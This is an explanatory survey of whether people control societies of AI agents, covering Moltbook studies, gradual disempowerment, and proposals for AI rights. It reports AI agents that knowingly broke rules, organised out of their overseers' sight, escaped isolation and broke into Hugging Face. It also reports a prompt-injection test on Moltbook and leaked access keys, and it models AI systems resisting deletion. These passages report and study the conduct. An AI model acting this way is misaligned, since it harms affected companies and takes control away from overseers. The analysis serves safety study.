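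The agents also had very little back-and-forth. Nearly 89% of comments replied directly to a post, and only 0.09% were two or more levels deep, whereas Reddit threads often go past ten levels. Of the pairs of agents that had any contact, 4.1% replied to each other. Just over half of all comments were exact copies of other comments, and one text appeared 10,637 times. Almost half of the submolts became inactive within an hour of their creation.

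Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and religion within three to five days. They measured this by counting keywords, but nearly 100,000 mentions of governance do not show that the agents formed a government. They themselves call the result an "illusion of sociality". *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) more cautiously suggests that the activity may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online, but leaves open that agents could have a social life quite unlike the human kind.

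### Whether the agents influence one another

A society changes its members, so some researchers tested whether Moltbook changed its agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), who have no connection to the Tsinghua study, made the most detailed attempt in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They used a language model to convert each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. This let them measure whether an agent's later posts moved closer in meaning to something it had seen.

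One test checked whether agents learned from votes. The researchers took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were more like the high-scoring ones. They repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled at random and got almost identical results, so the agents had not learned from approval. Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. On average, the agent's posts became no more similar to the one it had commented on, and the result was much the same for posts it had never interacted with.

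No agents stayed influential for long either. Each day a handful received far more attention than the rest, but the handful changed from day to day. When the researchers asked on the site who its influential members were, the answers did not agree, and some referred to things that did not exist. Li and colleagues conclude that how an agent develops depends mainly on its model and its initial instructions. This is good evidence that the agents do not form a society in any strong sense, and it fits the idea that the owners' choices decide what the agents write.

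Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a larger dataset of 148,000 agents followed over a month. They find that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce those norms on others. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites their work for the finding that agents drift from their assigned roles towards content that earns votes.

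The two studies may partly measure different things. An agent that reads a community's recent posts before writing could match their format each time and still keep to its own subjects over the long run. Agents may also sort themselves into communities that already suit them, which is how *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026) explains the distinct language of agent communities. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which studies how moods spread on the site, warns that links between replies show association, not cause. Controlled experiments can separate these explanations better than records of a public website. For now, the evidence that Moltbook's agents rarely hold a conversation is stronger than the evidence that they ignore one another.

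### Why role-play is not self-government

The argument that people still run these societies does not depend on any one percentage. Self-government would require agents to make their own rules, change their behavior because of them, and keep to them even when their owners wanted something else. Crustafarianism had tenets, but neither Li nor Zhang and colleagues report an agent that defied its owner because of them. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes Moltbook's agents as "closer to directed personas than independent actors" and calls their condition delegated agency, meaning that automated systems carry out instructions that people have written.

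Of the 629 agents that Li first classed as autonomous, 474 posted nothing more in the later part of the study, which also suggests that people still run these societies. Li attributes the silence to owners setting up the agents as experiments and then losing interest. Agents with a stake in their own community might have tried to stay.

Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school gives another reason for calm. He told Huamani that models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on a Reddit-like site for AIs will write a Reddit comment full of science fiction clichés. On this account, a manifesto against humanity reflects the model's training data and is not evidence of what the model will do. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for this view, having counted 21 posts friendly to humans for every hostile one.

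Sceptics often combine the argument that people dictate what agents write with the argument that agents imitate their training data, but only the first is about control. An owner who dictates a manifesto is in charge of it, whereas nobody chose a manifesto that a model wrote unprompted because it was trained on similar stories. Imitation makes a threat less credible as a statement of intent, but it doesn't show that a person controls the agent. An agent that imitates a hacker while it has access to real systems can do the same damage as one that intends harm.

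This view explains the July message board least well. People set the test and trained the agents to cooperate, but no owner told them to organise, and the agents' agreements changed their behaviour.

### Staged posts and real access

A post written as a performance can still act as an instruction to the agents that read it. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), these agents also work as personal assistants and coding agents, and posting is a sideline. An assistant that reads a hostile post may be handling its owner's email an hour later. *When Agents Talk* accepts that people configure the agents, but argues that the agents' behaviour "cannot be reduced to simple human activity". Once they are running, the agents respond to one another without pause, and the site's rankings determine which instructions and tools they come across.

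People have already tried to exploit this. Zhang and colleagues describe a post with hidden text that told any agent reading it to reply with the word "PINEAPPLE" and its username. This was a harmless way to find out which agents obey instructions from strangers, but the same method could carry a harmful command. About 4% of all content matched the researchers' patterns for attacks. Of the replies to attack posts, 7.5% warned others or reported the attack, 4.9% went along with it, and 17% discussed it as an interesting idea.

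A comment that agrees with an attack does not show that the agent carried it out, and pattern matching also picks up posts that only discuss attacks. The study shows a route by which an instruction could spread from agent to agent and cause damage outside the site, but it does not document a case of this happening. The researchers found 572 strings that looked like access keys in posts and comments by 101 agents, and anyone could have copied the genuine ones. For this kind of harm, it matters little whether a person or a model wrote the original message. Human control of the agents may even make the harm worse, because a person who controls one popular account could reach thousands of other people's assistants.

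People's influence over the agents may also shrink. Owners shape an agent's character mainly through its SOUL.md file, but some let the agent edit that file. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) notes documented cases in which such agents drifted in personality or became hostile. The owner of such an agent wrote the original file but may not have read the current version. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February that Moltbook might be a passing fad but that OpenClaw was not. If he is right, more agents will run for longer with less attention from their owners, and evidence from Moltbook's first two weeks will apply to them less and less.

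Li reports that human influence halves in less than one round of replies, but the study measured influence by word count. Posts that Li attributed to human prompting averaged 119 words, while the second level of replies to them averaged 16, which mainly shows that replies are shorter than posts. How quickly an owner's instructions lose influence as agents talk to one another remains unknown.

### Moltbook under Meta

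Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and brought its team into Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division. A spokesperson said the deal would produce new ways for agents to work for people and businesses. The site is still running. On 6 June it listed 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them, about 7%, as human-verified.

Since February, anyone who posts has also had to quickly solve a lobster-themed maths puzzle written in garbled text, which is easy for language models but not for people. But a person can pass the puzzle to a model and then post whatever they like, so a correct answer shows only that an AI was involved at some point, not that it wrote the post.

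The purchase gives one company the power to change the forum's rules or close it. The shutdown in early February showed that closing the forum would completely stop the agents from posting there. The agents would keep running, however, because OpenClaw agents run on their owners' machines and only the owners can switch them off.

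## The view that control can be lost without any agent rebelling

Moltbook's users can switch off their own agents, and OpenAI could have ended every run in July. An off switch works best against an agent that misbehaves. It is less useful when every agent does what its principal asked and the harm comes from how the agents affect one another, because it isn't obvious which agent to switch off. It is also less useful once people depend on agents so heavily that stopping them would do more damage than letting them run.

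These problems lead to two separate arguments that people can lose control without a rebellion. The argument from interaction is that well-behaved agents can together produce a result that nobody wants. The argument from handover is that people pass one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they can't take the decisions back. Some writers call this passive loss of control. Interaction could go wrong in minutes, among agents with modest powers. Handover would take longer, and it could happen even if the AI systems never communicated with each other.

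### How restraint dies out

Bariach and Law use a hundred fishing boats to illustrate the argument from interaction. A voice on the radio warns the captains that whales are near. Ninety boats turn back, some because their captains can't bear to hurt the animals and others because they fear a fine. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, so fewer captains may turn back next time.

Suppose a boat earns 10 from a day's fishing, but every boat that fishes damages the shared waters, which costs each boat in the fleet 0.2, including the one fishing. A boat that turns back earns nothing and still loses 0.2 for each boat that fishes.

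| Boats that fish | Result for a boat that turns back | Result for a boat that fishes, no fine | Result for a boat that fishes, average fine of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 | 8 | −4 |
| 50 | −10 | 0 | −12 |
| 90 | −18 | −8 | −20 |
| 100 | – | −10 | −22 |

Without a fine, a boat that fishes always ends up 10 ahead of one that turns back. But each boat loses 10 if all hundred boats fish, and nothing if they all turn back. Captains can therefore ruin the waters together even if they all want them healthy. The last column adds a fine of 24 that half of the offenders have to pay. This costs a boat that fishes 12 on average, more than the 10 it gains by fishing, so turning back is the better choice however many others fish.

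Captains with a conscience might turn back every time, whether or not they faced a fine. But their boats would earn less, and the owners could replace them with captains who fish. If a tenth of the restrained captains were replaced each season, fewer than half of the fleet would turn back after six seasons. AI agents could be replaced much faster. A firm whose purchasing agent refuses to mislead suppliers could switch to a less scrupulous one in an afternoon. Restraint would disappear from the market without any agent changing its values.

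The fishing example shows how bad behaviour drives out good, but it starts with ten boats that ignore the warning. Bariach and Law also make the bolder claim that agents that are each aligned, meaning they act in accordance with human values, may not be aligned as a group. A bank run illustrates this better. Suppose ten thousand assistants each look after one customer's savings at the same bank. A false rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, and every assistant moves its customer's money elsewhere, as a careful customer would want. The sound bank fails because everyone withdraws at once. Human customers have caused such runs for centuries, but they hear rumours at different times and some don't bother to act. Instances of a single model would probably all reach the same conclusion within seconds of one another.

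Bariach and Law call such populations "unruly swarms", because nobody can predict what they will do by aligning each agent individually.

### Why tests of single models miss the problem

A developer who tested one of these banking assistants would see it protect a customer's savings and would have no reason to fail it. Fortunato, writing in Social Europe in September 2026, argues that regulators also miss the risks that models create together. The European Union's AI Act focuses on evaluating each advanced model, attacking it to find weaknesses and reducing its risks. Before the financial crisis, regulators similarly examined individual banks rather than the system they formed, although even a solvent bank can contribute to instability.

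Fortunato's main example is the July message board, where agents got around their limits without needing hostile intentions. The incident supports the argument from interaction only in part, because METR found that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. Testing one agent with an impossible task might have shown that it would cheat, but it could not have shown how the attack would spread once agents could see others taking part. Communication seems to have multiplied a fault the agents already had, which is weaker evidence for the argument than a bad outcome produced by good agents would be. The collusion in the simulated markets that Lee and colleagues reviewed is closer to that case, because those agents were pursuing the profit they had been set to make.

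The companies that build agents face a dilemma much like the captains'. Fortunato notes that a company may sincerely want safe AI and still lose ground to competitors if it slows down, and that governments hesitate to restrain firms they regard as strategic assets. Courts would struggle to correct this afterwards. Liability law requires an actor whose action caused the harm, and the bank run has ten thousand such actors, none of whom did anything wrong.

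### A harbourmaster for agents

Bariach and Law want people to invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents meet as in the alignment of each family of models. They draw on Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought that people with no common power over them would live in constant conflict. Hobbes proposed a sovereign who could enforce rules, rather than trying to make each person better. Agents still lack a counterpart to the laws, reputations and norms that restrain people. Fortunato likewise wants regulators to protect the resilience of the whole system, and says they must also examine the economic incentives behind it.

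Some of these institutions could be simple. The bank could prevent the run by delaying every large withdrawal by a day, without retraining any of the assistants. The fleet's problem is harder because it requires penalties, and someone has to know which agent broke the rule before penalizing it. On Moltbook, where nothing limited registrations, an agent with a bad reputation could easily have come back under another name. An agent with no money of its own also can't pay a fine, so the institution would have to fine its principal or shut the agent out of the market.

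Training still matters, as Bariach and Law acknowledge, and a group with two rogue agents is easier to police than one with fifty. But human supervisors could not keep up with agents that negotiate and trade at machine speed. Fortunato thinks AI systems may eventually supervise other AI systems for this reason. Humans would then be handing more control to AI in order to manage the problems that arise when agents interact.

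### Why institutions have served people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over their civilisation even if AI improves only step by step and AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Competition would drive this handover, as machines became a better choice than people for work, decisions, art and even companionship.

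Laws and elections are part of why societies have served human interests, but Kulveit's follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, says the main reason is that economies, states and cultures could not function without people.

An economy needs workers, and employers have to pay them. Workers spend their wages, so businesses have good reason to make what people want. If AI systems did most of the work for less, people would lose their wages and their part in business decisions, and production could gradually stop meeting their needs.

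A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler has a reason to keep people educated and healthy. One reader of Kulveit's post contrasts countries that need skilled workers with countries that have gold near a port, whose rulers can do without schools and hospitals. Tax revenue from AI companies could have the same effect as the gold. Politicians would keep their offices but might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of the argument, describes the outcome as an effective state that citizens have no means to help govern.

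Cultures have depended on people to spread them, so a belief that leaves its followers poor or dead tends to die out. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such a belief whatever happened to its human followers, which would weaken this check on harmful beliefs.

Drift in one domain can speed up drift in the others. People without wages have less money for political campaigns and cannot threaten to strike. A state that depends on AI companies for revenue has reason to protect them from regulation, which would let them replace people faster. AI-made news, films and conversation could persuade people that handing more decisions to AI is sensible or even right, which would weaken opposition in politics and business. All of this can happen without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk existential because people need substantial resources to live well and could end up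 with too little influence to secure them.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a narrower route, in which AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities. A government could prevent this fairly easily by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Kulveit's version is harder to stop because of the feedback between domains, since a state that no longer needed its citizens might have little reason to pay them.

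### Counting who decides

Some proposals for reforming government already call for handing a good deal of control to AI agents. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) describes one from a group led by Luukas Ilves, Estonia's former chief information officer. Lawmakers would set a broad goal, such as a target for air quality, and agents would continuously turn it into regulations as new data arrived. Lawmakers would still choose the target, but the agents could end up deciding which factories had to close.

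In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose a way to measure such shifts using social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

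Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose influence. Disenfranchisement removes people from decisions, AI enfranchisement gives AI systems a share in decisions, and agenda control lets AI systems shape the options people choose from.

| Change to the committee | Voters | Votes needed | Minimal decisive coalitions | Of these, all human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |
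| Disenfranchisement: two people leave | 3 people | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| AI enfranchisement: two AI systems join | 5 people, 2 AI systems | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Agenda control: an AI system picks the options | 5 people | 3 | 10 | 10 |

After two AI systems join the five people, any four of the people can still outvote them. But 30 of the 35 possible four-vote majorities depend on the vote of at least one AI system.

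These figures do not measure agenda control. If an AI system cuts forty proposals to three before the committee meets, the same ten human coalitions decide, but none of them can choose a proposal it never saw. In RAND's 2026 interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux calls this mechanism the most subtle. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in high-stakes decisions. A committee could meet that minimum and still see only what an AI system had selected, unless the minimum also applied to drawing up the shortlist.

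In their model, the erosion ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator or a committee that must be unanimous, so it matters who belongs to it as well as how many coalitions there are. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover power from AI systems in that position. Only one involves resistance from the AI systems, which would have to agree to return the power. The other two are that people might have lost the necessary skills and that removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

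### What agents add to markets and bureaucracies

Long before AI, markets and bureaucracies produced results that nobody chose. Fortunato mentions schools that teach to the test and companies that sacrifice long-term aims to quarterly targets. But today's institutions consist of people, who can stop cooperating. A clerk can leak a document, workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire. An institution that runs on agents no longer needs these people's cooperation. Agents also act faster than anyone can object, and instances of one model can make the same mistake in thousands of offices at once. Speed and copying strengthen the argument from interaction, and the loss of people's power to refuse matters most for handover.

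Another reader of Kulveit's post asks why, if usefulness explains so much, modern economies support so many people who contribute nothing to them. One reply is that the people who do contribute care about those who don't. This only partly defends the argument. Such care protects pensioners as long as someone in the family has influence, and in Kulveit's scenario hardly anyone does. But the support these people receive also shows that societies have built lasting protections for those with no economic power, and some of these might survive a change in who does the work.

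### Whether everyone would lose power

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that people might lose their wages but doubts that all of them would lose power. Somebody would still own the capital, and AI systems could invest it for the owners. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. He argues that, unless the AI is misaligned, the more likely result is that a small group of people gains extreme power. In notes he describes as very rough, he guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

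Property protects its owners only while a state enforces their rights, so Davidson's economic argument depends on the state remaining loyal to them. Kulveit calls this kind of reasoning a shell game, in which each expert expects a system outside their field to solve the problem. Davidson also offers a separate argument about the state, based on its leaders' self-interest, so his case is not simply circular.

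Defenders of the argument from handover also doubt that formal power is enough to keep people in control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over the money. AI systems that served an institution might likewise leave its leader in office but largely ignore him. The comparison is imperfect because English kings did not lose their power through drift alone. Their opponents beheaded Charles I and drove James II from the throne. If today's leaders resisted as hard and AI systems overcame them, people would have lost control through something close to a rebellion.

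The disagreement also depends on what "aligned" means. An AI system that does what its developer wants can still help the developer drive out firms that employ people. A system that served humanity as a whole might refuse, but that standard is much more demanding. If Davidson is right that power would become concentrated, most people would still lose control, though a few would keep it.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks it could be a grave mistake to withhold control from aligned AI that would do better. Boudreaux describes agency as the capacity that lets people set and pursue everything else they value. On his view, people would lose something even if someone else made excellent decisions for them. This disagreement is about what people should want, so more evidence about AI's competence could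 not settle it.

Davidson found one version of gradual disempowerment more convincing than he had expected. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and businesses gain an advantage from AI that is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. People adopt beliefs that justify using it, and most prefer AI that plays down the problem to AI that tells them the truth. Those who object use AI less, and their share of wealth and influence shrinks. They are in the same position as the captains who turned back, except that their competitors are people.

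### Whether people would push back

A slow process leaves time to respond, and Davidson expects people to understand the problem much better once it begins. Jedlička criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes disempowerment worse, when protest, regulation and open conflict could slow or reverse it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door that people may decide not to go through. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause social upheaval before such AI exists.

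This criticism makes a smooth loss of human power less plausible, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. People can resist most effectively while employers and governments still need them, which is also when the danger is hardest to see. One reader of Kulveit's post warns that "gradual" sounds like decades, but the process might take anywhere from a few months to several years. If people also lose the skills needed to take back control, as Boudreaux fears, waiting for clear proof could leave them unable to do so.

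AI could also give people more influence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help citizens vote on hundreds of ballot questions, far more than they could study alone, and so control policy in more detail. But an assistant that summarised hundreds of questions would shape what each voter learned about them, which comes close to agenda control. A discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* raises doubts about whether everyone would get a loyal AI representative and whether that would be enough.

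### Handover so far

Events in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to individual steps in the argument, but not to its conclusion that whole societies could permanently lose control. In July, OpenAI had full authority over its agents but did not know what they were doing, which is the gap Fortunato describes between formal authority and effective control. Some OpenClaw users let their agents edit the files that define the agents' characters. This gives up a little control, but users can still take it back by reading the file and undoing the changes.

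The investigation of the July incident is a better example of handover than the incident itself. The investigators had far more transcripts than they could read, so they gave the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was sensible, but it gave the model something like agenda control, since its summaries presumably influenced which passages the investigators examined. They could still open a transcript and check it. Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making. For this investigation, that would mean finding out how much of the work three people could have done without the model.

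## The view that some independence for AI communities is acceptable

Most warnings about loss of control assume that more human control over AI is better. Davidson questioned this, suggesting that people could be wrong to withhold decisions from AI systems that would decide well. Other writers question it on different grounds, which are easy to confuse: that people may leave AI communities alone while they do no harm, that people owe them freedom, and that giving AI systems some freedom would make people safer.

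A person can hold any of these views without the others. Someone who sees no point in closing Moltbook need not think its agents have a right to it. A government could give AI systems legal rights purely to protect its citizens, just as governments let companies own property without believing companies have feelings.

### Whether people owe AI systems freedom

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, points out that people judge control differently depending on who controls whom. The Stoics admired self-control for its own sake, and Kant counted it as part of a person's inner worth. But almost everyone thinks it wrong for one person to control another completely, as a slave owner does. If an AI system were a person, or even represented one, people would face what Nyholm calls a control dilemma, because giving up control might be dangerous but keeping it might be wrong.

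Nyholm's main example is the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Elon Musk presented in 2021. Musk promised that it would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm thinks it would be troubling to want such complete power over a more lifelike version, though these are sensible precautions with a machine. He doubts that robots will ever have minds like ours, and his objection is mainly symbolic, similar to the objection that violence against a lifelike robot can glamorise violence against people. He would rather companies avoided making humanoid robots unless they had a strong reason.

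For software agents like those on Moltbook, Nyholm's argument mostly favours control. He suggests that a program can be an extension of its user, so controlling it is a form of self-control. A company that loses control of its agents is then a little like a driver who drinks too much and loses control of the car. The argument works well for an assistant that books a holiday, but less well for an agent that takes assignments from strangers on a message board, because such an agent is harder to see as part of its user.

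Some philosophers whom Nyholm discusses go further. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that AI systems could become persons if they developed the right capacities. John Danaher thinks people should treat a robot as a person if it consistently behaves like one, even if it is only a good imitation. These writers mostly have robots in mind. If Danaher's test also applied to software, Moltbook's agents would not be disqualified even if they only imitate their training data, but agents that rarely hold a conversation would probably fail the test anyway.

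In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) doubt that anyone can soon settle whether AI systems matter morally. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness is enough for a being to matter morally or whether it must also feel pleasure and pain, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. Denying protection to AI systems that can suffer would be a moral catastrophe, so the uncertainty is a reason for care. It is a much weaker reason to let AI communities govern themselves. Animals can suffer too, and most people think they owe animals protection from cruelty rather than self-government.

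*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) cites a 2023 reply to Nyholm by Vacek, who defends limited but considerable control over AI. Vacek argues that nobody should want complete control, because an AI system that could do nothing on its own would lose most of its usefulness. Even full persons accept considerable control by others. The head of a research project can insist that the team meets its goals, and a teacher can stop pupils from cheating. These powers extend only as far as the role, so an employer should not interfere with an employee's religion. Similarly, the owner of an emotional support robot could make sure that it was safe and did its job, but should not order it to hurt someone.

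This is a good answer to the idea that controlling someone else is always wrong. But employees agree to take instructions and can resign, and pupils are controlled only until they grow up. Vacek leaves open whether a robot could ever hand over control voluntarily. If an agent were a person, its owner would resemble an employer only if the agent could refuse the work.

### How rights could make people safer

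Salib and Goldstein set aside the question of whether AI systems have moral standing. They want advanced AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already do, because they think this would make a catastrophic conflict with people less likely. Their proposal is for future AI systems that plan far ahead, have goals that conflict with people's, and might win a fight against humanity but are not certain to.

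Under present law, such a system would be its developer's property. If the system shared only 40% of the developer's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the developer would have good reason to delete it, and the AI would have good reason to resist because it could not pursue its goals after deletion. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a two-player game between humans and AI systems. The payoffs are illustrative, and each pair below gives the AI systems' payoff first.

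| AI systems | Humans | No rights for AI | Right not to be deleted | Contract and property rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack or exploit | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Attack | Cooperate | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Cooperate | Attack or exploit | 0 / 5,000 | 1,500 / 3,500 | 0 / 5,000 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3,000 / 3,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 | Over 5,000 each |

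Without rights, each side does better by attacking, whether the other side holds back (5,000 rather than 3,000) or attacks (1,000 rather than 0). Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving one another alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI systems already expect people to destroy them.

A right not to be deleted raises the payoff for AI systems that obey people who exploit them. They obey because they get 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. But this peace is fragile. The AI systems must get more than 1,000, or they will fight. People must get more than 3,000, or they will do better to stop exploiting the AI systems, which would then gain by attacking. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 to the attacker instead of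 5,000, there would not be enough, and no version of this right could keep the peace. People also lose something every time they honour the right, so AI systems might doubt that people would keep their word.

Contracts are different because humans and AIs both gain from them. The two sides could make ordinary deals even though they could not rely on a peace treaty, since a war might leave no court to enforce it. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In the model, each deal gives both sides a payoff of 3. An attack gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends all trade, so trading is worth more than attacking if it lasts for at least 1,667 deals.

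Peace is still not guaranteed. A side that expects an attack does best to attack as well, because it then gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal people's intention to trade, so that neither side would strike first out of fear.

They also claim that if the players cared less about later deals, it would generally just take more deals for peace to become the better choice. This holds only if the value of deals falls very slowly. If each deal were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and an attack would be worth more. A small chance after each deal that trade would end for good would have the same effect. The argument therefore depends on both sides expecting trade to last, though this example doesn't refute it, because the numbers are invented.

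### Whether people would have anything to sell

Trade can last only as long as people have something that AI systems want. People could sell land and other resources, but only once. After that, trade would depend on AI systems continuing to value human work, and the proposal relies on this assumption more than any other.

Salib and Goldstein defend this view with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that was better than people at everything might likewise pay them to look after its servers, so that it could use its computing power for something it valued more.

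Whether this works depends on what the AI is short of. An AI short of advanced chips could gain by hiring people, because people don't need those chips to live. They do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage either. The lawyer would never pay the accountant more than $500, however high the accountant's rent is. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence because employers and governments will stop needing them. If they are right, the rights proposal would fail for the same reason, since AI systems would gain little from trading with people.

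The evidence that trade brings peace comes from human societies. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but in neither case could one side copy itself overnight or do all of the other's work, as AIs might.

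### How much freedom the proposal gives

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems some rights, but they oppose any right for these systems to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They warn that AI systems able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves might no longer have a reason to keep the peace. The agents on the July message board fit this description, since most were instances of one model and they talked where OpenAI wasn't looking. Under Salib and Goldstein's rules, such agents might own property but could not organise in secret.

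Rights could also make a conflict worse. An AI not yet strong enough to defeat people might spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or research to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that the AI would attack anyway without rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict, although people might then face a stronger opponent. This reply depends on their claim that conflict is almost certain without rights. If developers could keep such an AI contained, giving it property would create an avoidable danger.

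Salib and Goldstein class today's systems as too weak for rights to matter much, because people can reliably control them. The July incident casts more doubt on the claim of reliable control than on the claim that the systems are weak, because OpenAI could have ended every run but did not know that it needed to.

### Leaving AI communities alone

Chin and colleagues argue that being in control is mainly about setting goals and reaching them, and only partly about what other things do. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and will go hungry even after a great harvest. People might therefore keep control of what they care about without directly controlling every AI system. For example, a town that wants a reliable food supply needs to know that deliveries will arrive, but it doesn't need to approve every message between the agents that plan the routes.

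This is the best argument for leaving harmless AI communities alone, because it doesn't depend on whether agents are persons or would trade with us. It also shows when people should intervene. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption, even if no AI system gains control of anything. For example, Hugging Face had to rebuild one of its core clusters in July, although the agents were not trying to run the company.

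A harmless community can also become harmful quickly. The July board went from a request for ideas to a break-in at Hugging Face in less than three days. Anyone who leaves a community alone therefore needs reserve control, which is a working power to intervene that they leave unused while things go acceptably. Meta has this power over the Moltbook forum, but not over the agents that post there.

### The case against building fully autonomous agents

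People could avoid many of these problems by never building agents they might be unable to stop. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues take this position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, and would accept only agents that stay within set limits and under some human control.

This would rule out many of the AI systems to which Salib and Goldstein want to give rights, but they agree that a ban on dangerous, misaligned AI might be wise if it were feasible. They doubt that it is, because of political obstacles and rivalry between states, so they ask what the law should do if companies build such AI anyway. Nyholm also comes close to Mitchell's position, since he would rather have AI that extends people's own agency than robots that would create his dilemma.

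However, more direct control does not always make people safer. Nyholm uses an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car causes a major crash by immediately obeying a passenger who tells it to stop on a highway. This is a good reason not to let passengers override a car whenever they like, but it does not justify abandoning all limits. A car that pulled over at the next safe place would still be under human control.

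A ban on design would also fail to cover agents that become more independent than anyone intended. In July, OpenAI meant to keep its test agents isolated, but they got out. Mitchell's standard would require developers to show both what they designed their agents to do and what the agents could do if they tried to get around their limits.

### Whether people could take rights back

People might also find rights for AI systems impossible to withdraw. This objection is hard for Salib and Goldstein to answer because, by their own reasoning, an AI has a reason to cooperate only if it believes that people will keep their promises. Rights that people could cancel at any time would not reassure it, but making those rights permanent would prevent people from reversing the policy if it turned out to be a mistake.

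Salib and Goldstein propose that courts uphold an AI's contracts and property only while it refrains from increasing its power to harm people. The AI might also have to record how it used its computing power and share copies of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If it broke the rules, it could lose money or the right to do certain kinds of business, as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. An AI without rights has no money or business to lose, so granting it rights would give people new ways to punish it. Rights would also move some control from the developer, who could no longer delete the AI freely, to courts and regulators.

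These penalties would work only if regulators noticed the offence and the AI could not resist punishment. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a court would probably be slower. Salib and Goldstein therefore also want people to invest in defences, such as a shutdown system or a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. They argue that even an imperfect shutdown system would make an attack too risky to be worthwhile.

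They also note that foreign companies can make contracts in countries where they cannot vote, and that few governments tax them so heavily that the right to make contracts becomes worthless. This suggests that limited rights can be stable. But a country can usually manage without any one foreign company. If AI systems ran its hospitals and collected its taxes, the gains from trade that gave the systems a reason to keep the peace would also make it very hard for people to stop dealing with them.

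## How to define control over a system of many agents

People who disagree about whether agent societies are out of control often agree about the facts. For example, nobody disputes that OpenAI could have ended its agents' runs in July but did not know it needed to. Whether OpenAI was in control that week depends on what control means, and most writers have defined it with a single AI system in mind.

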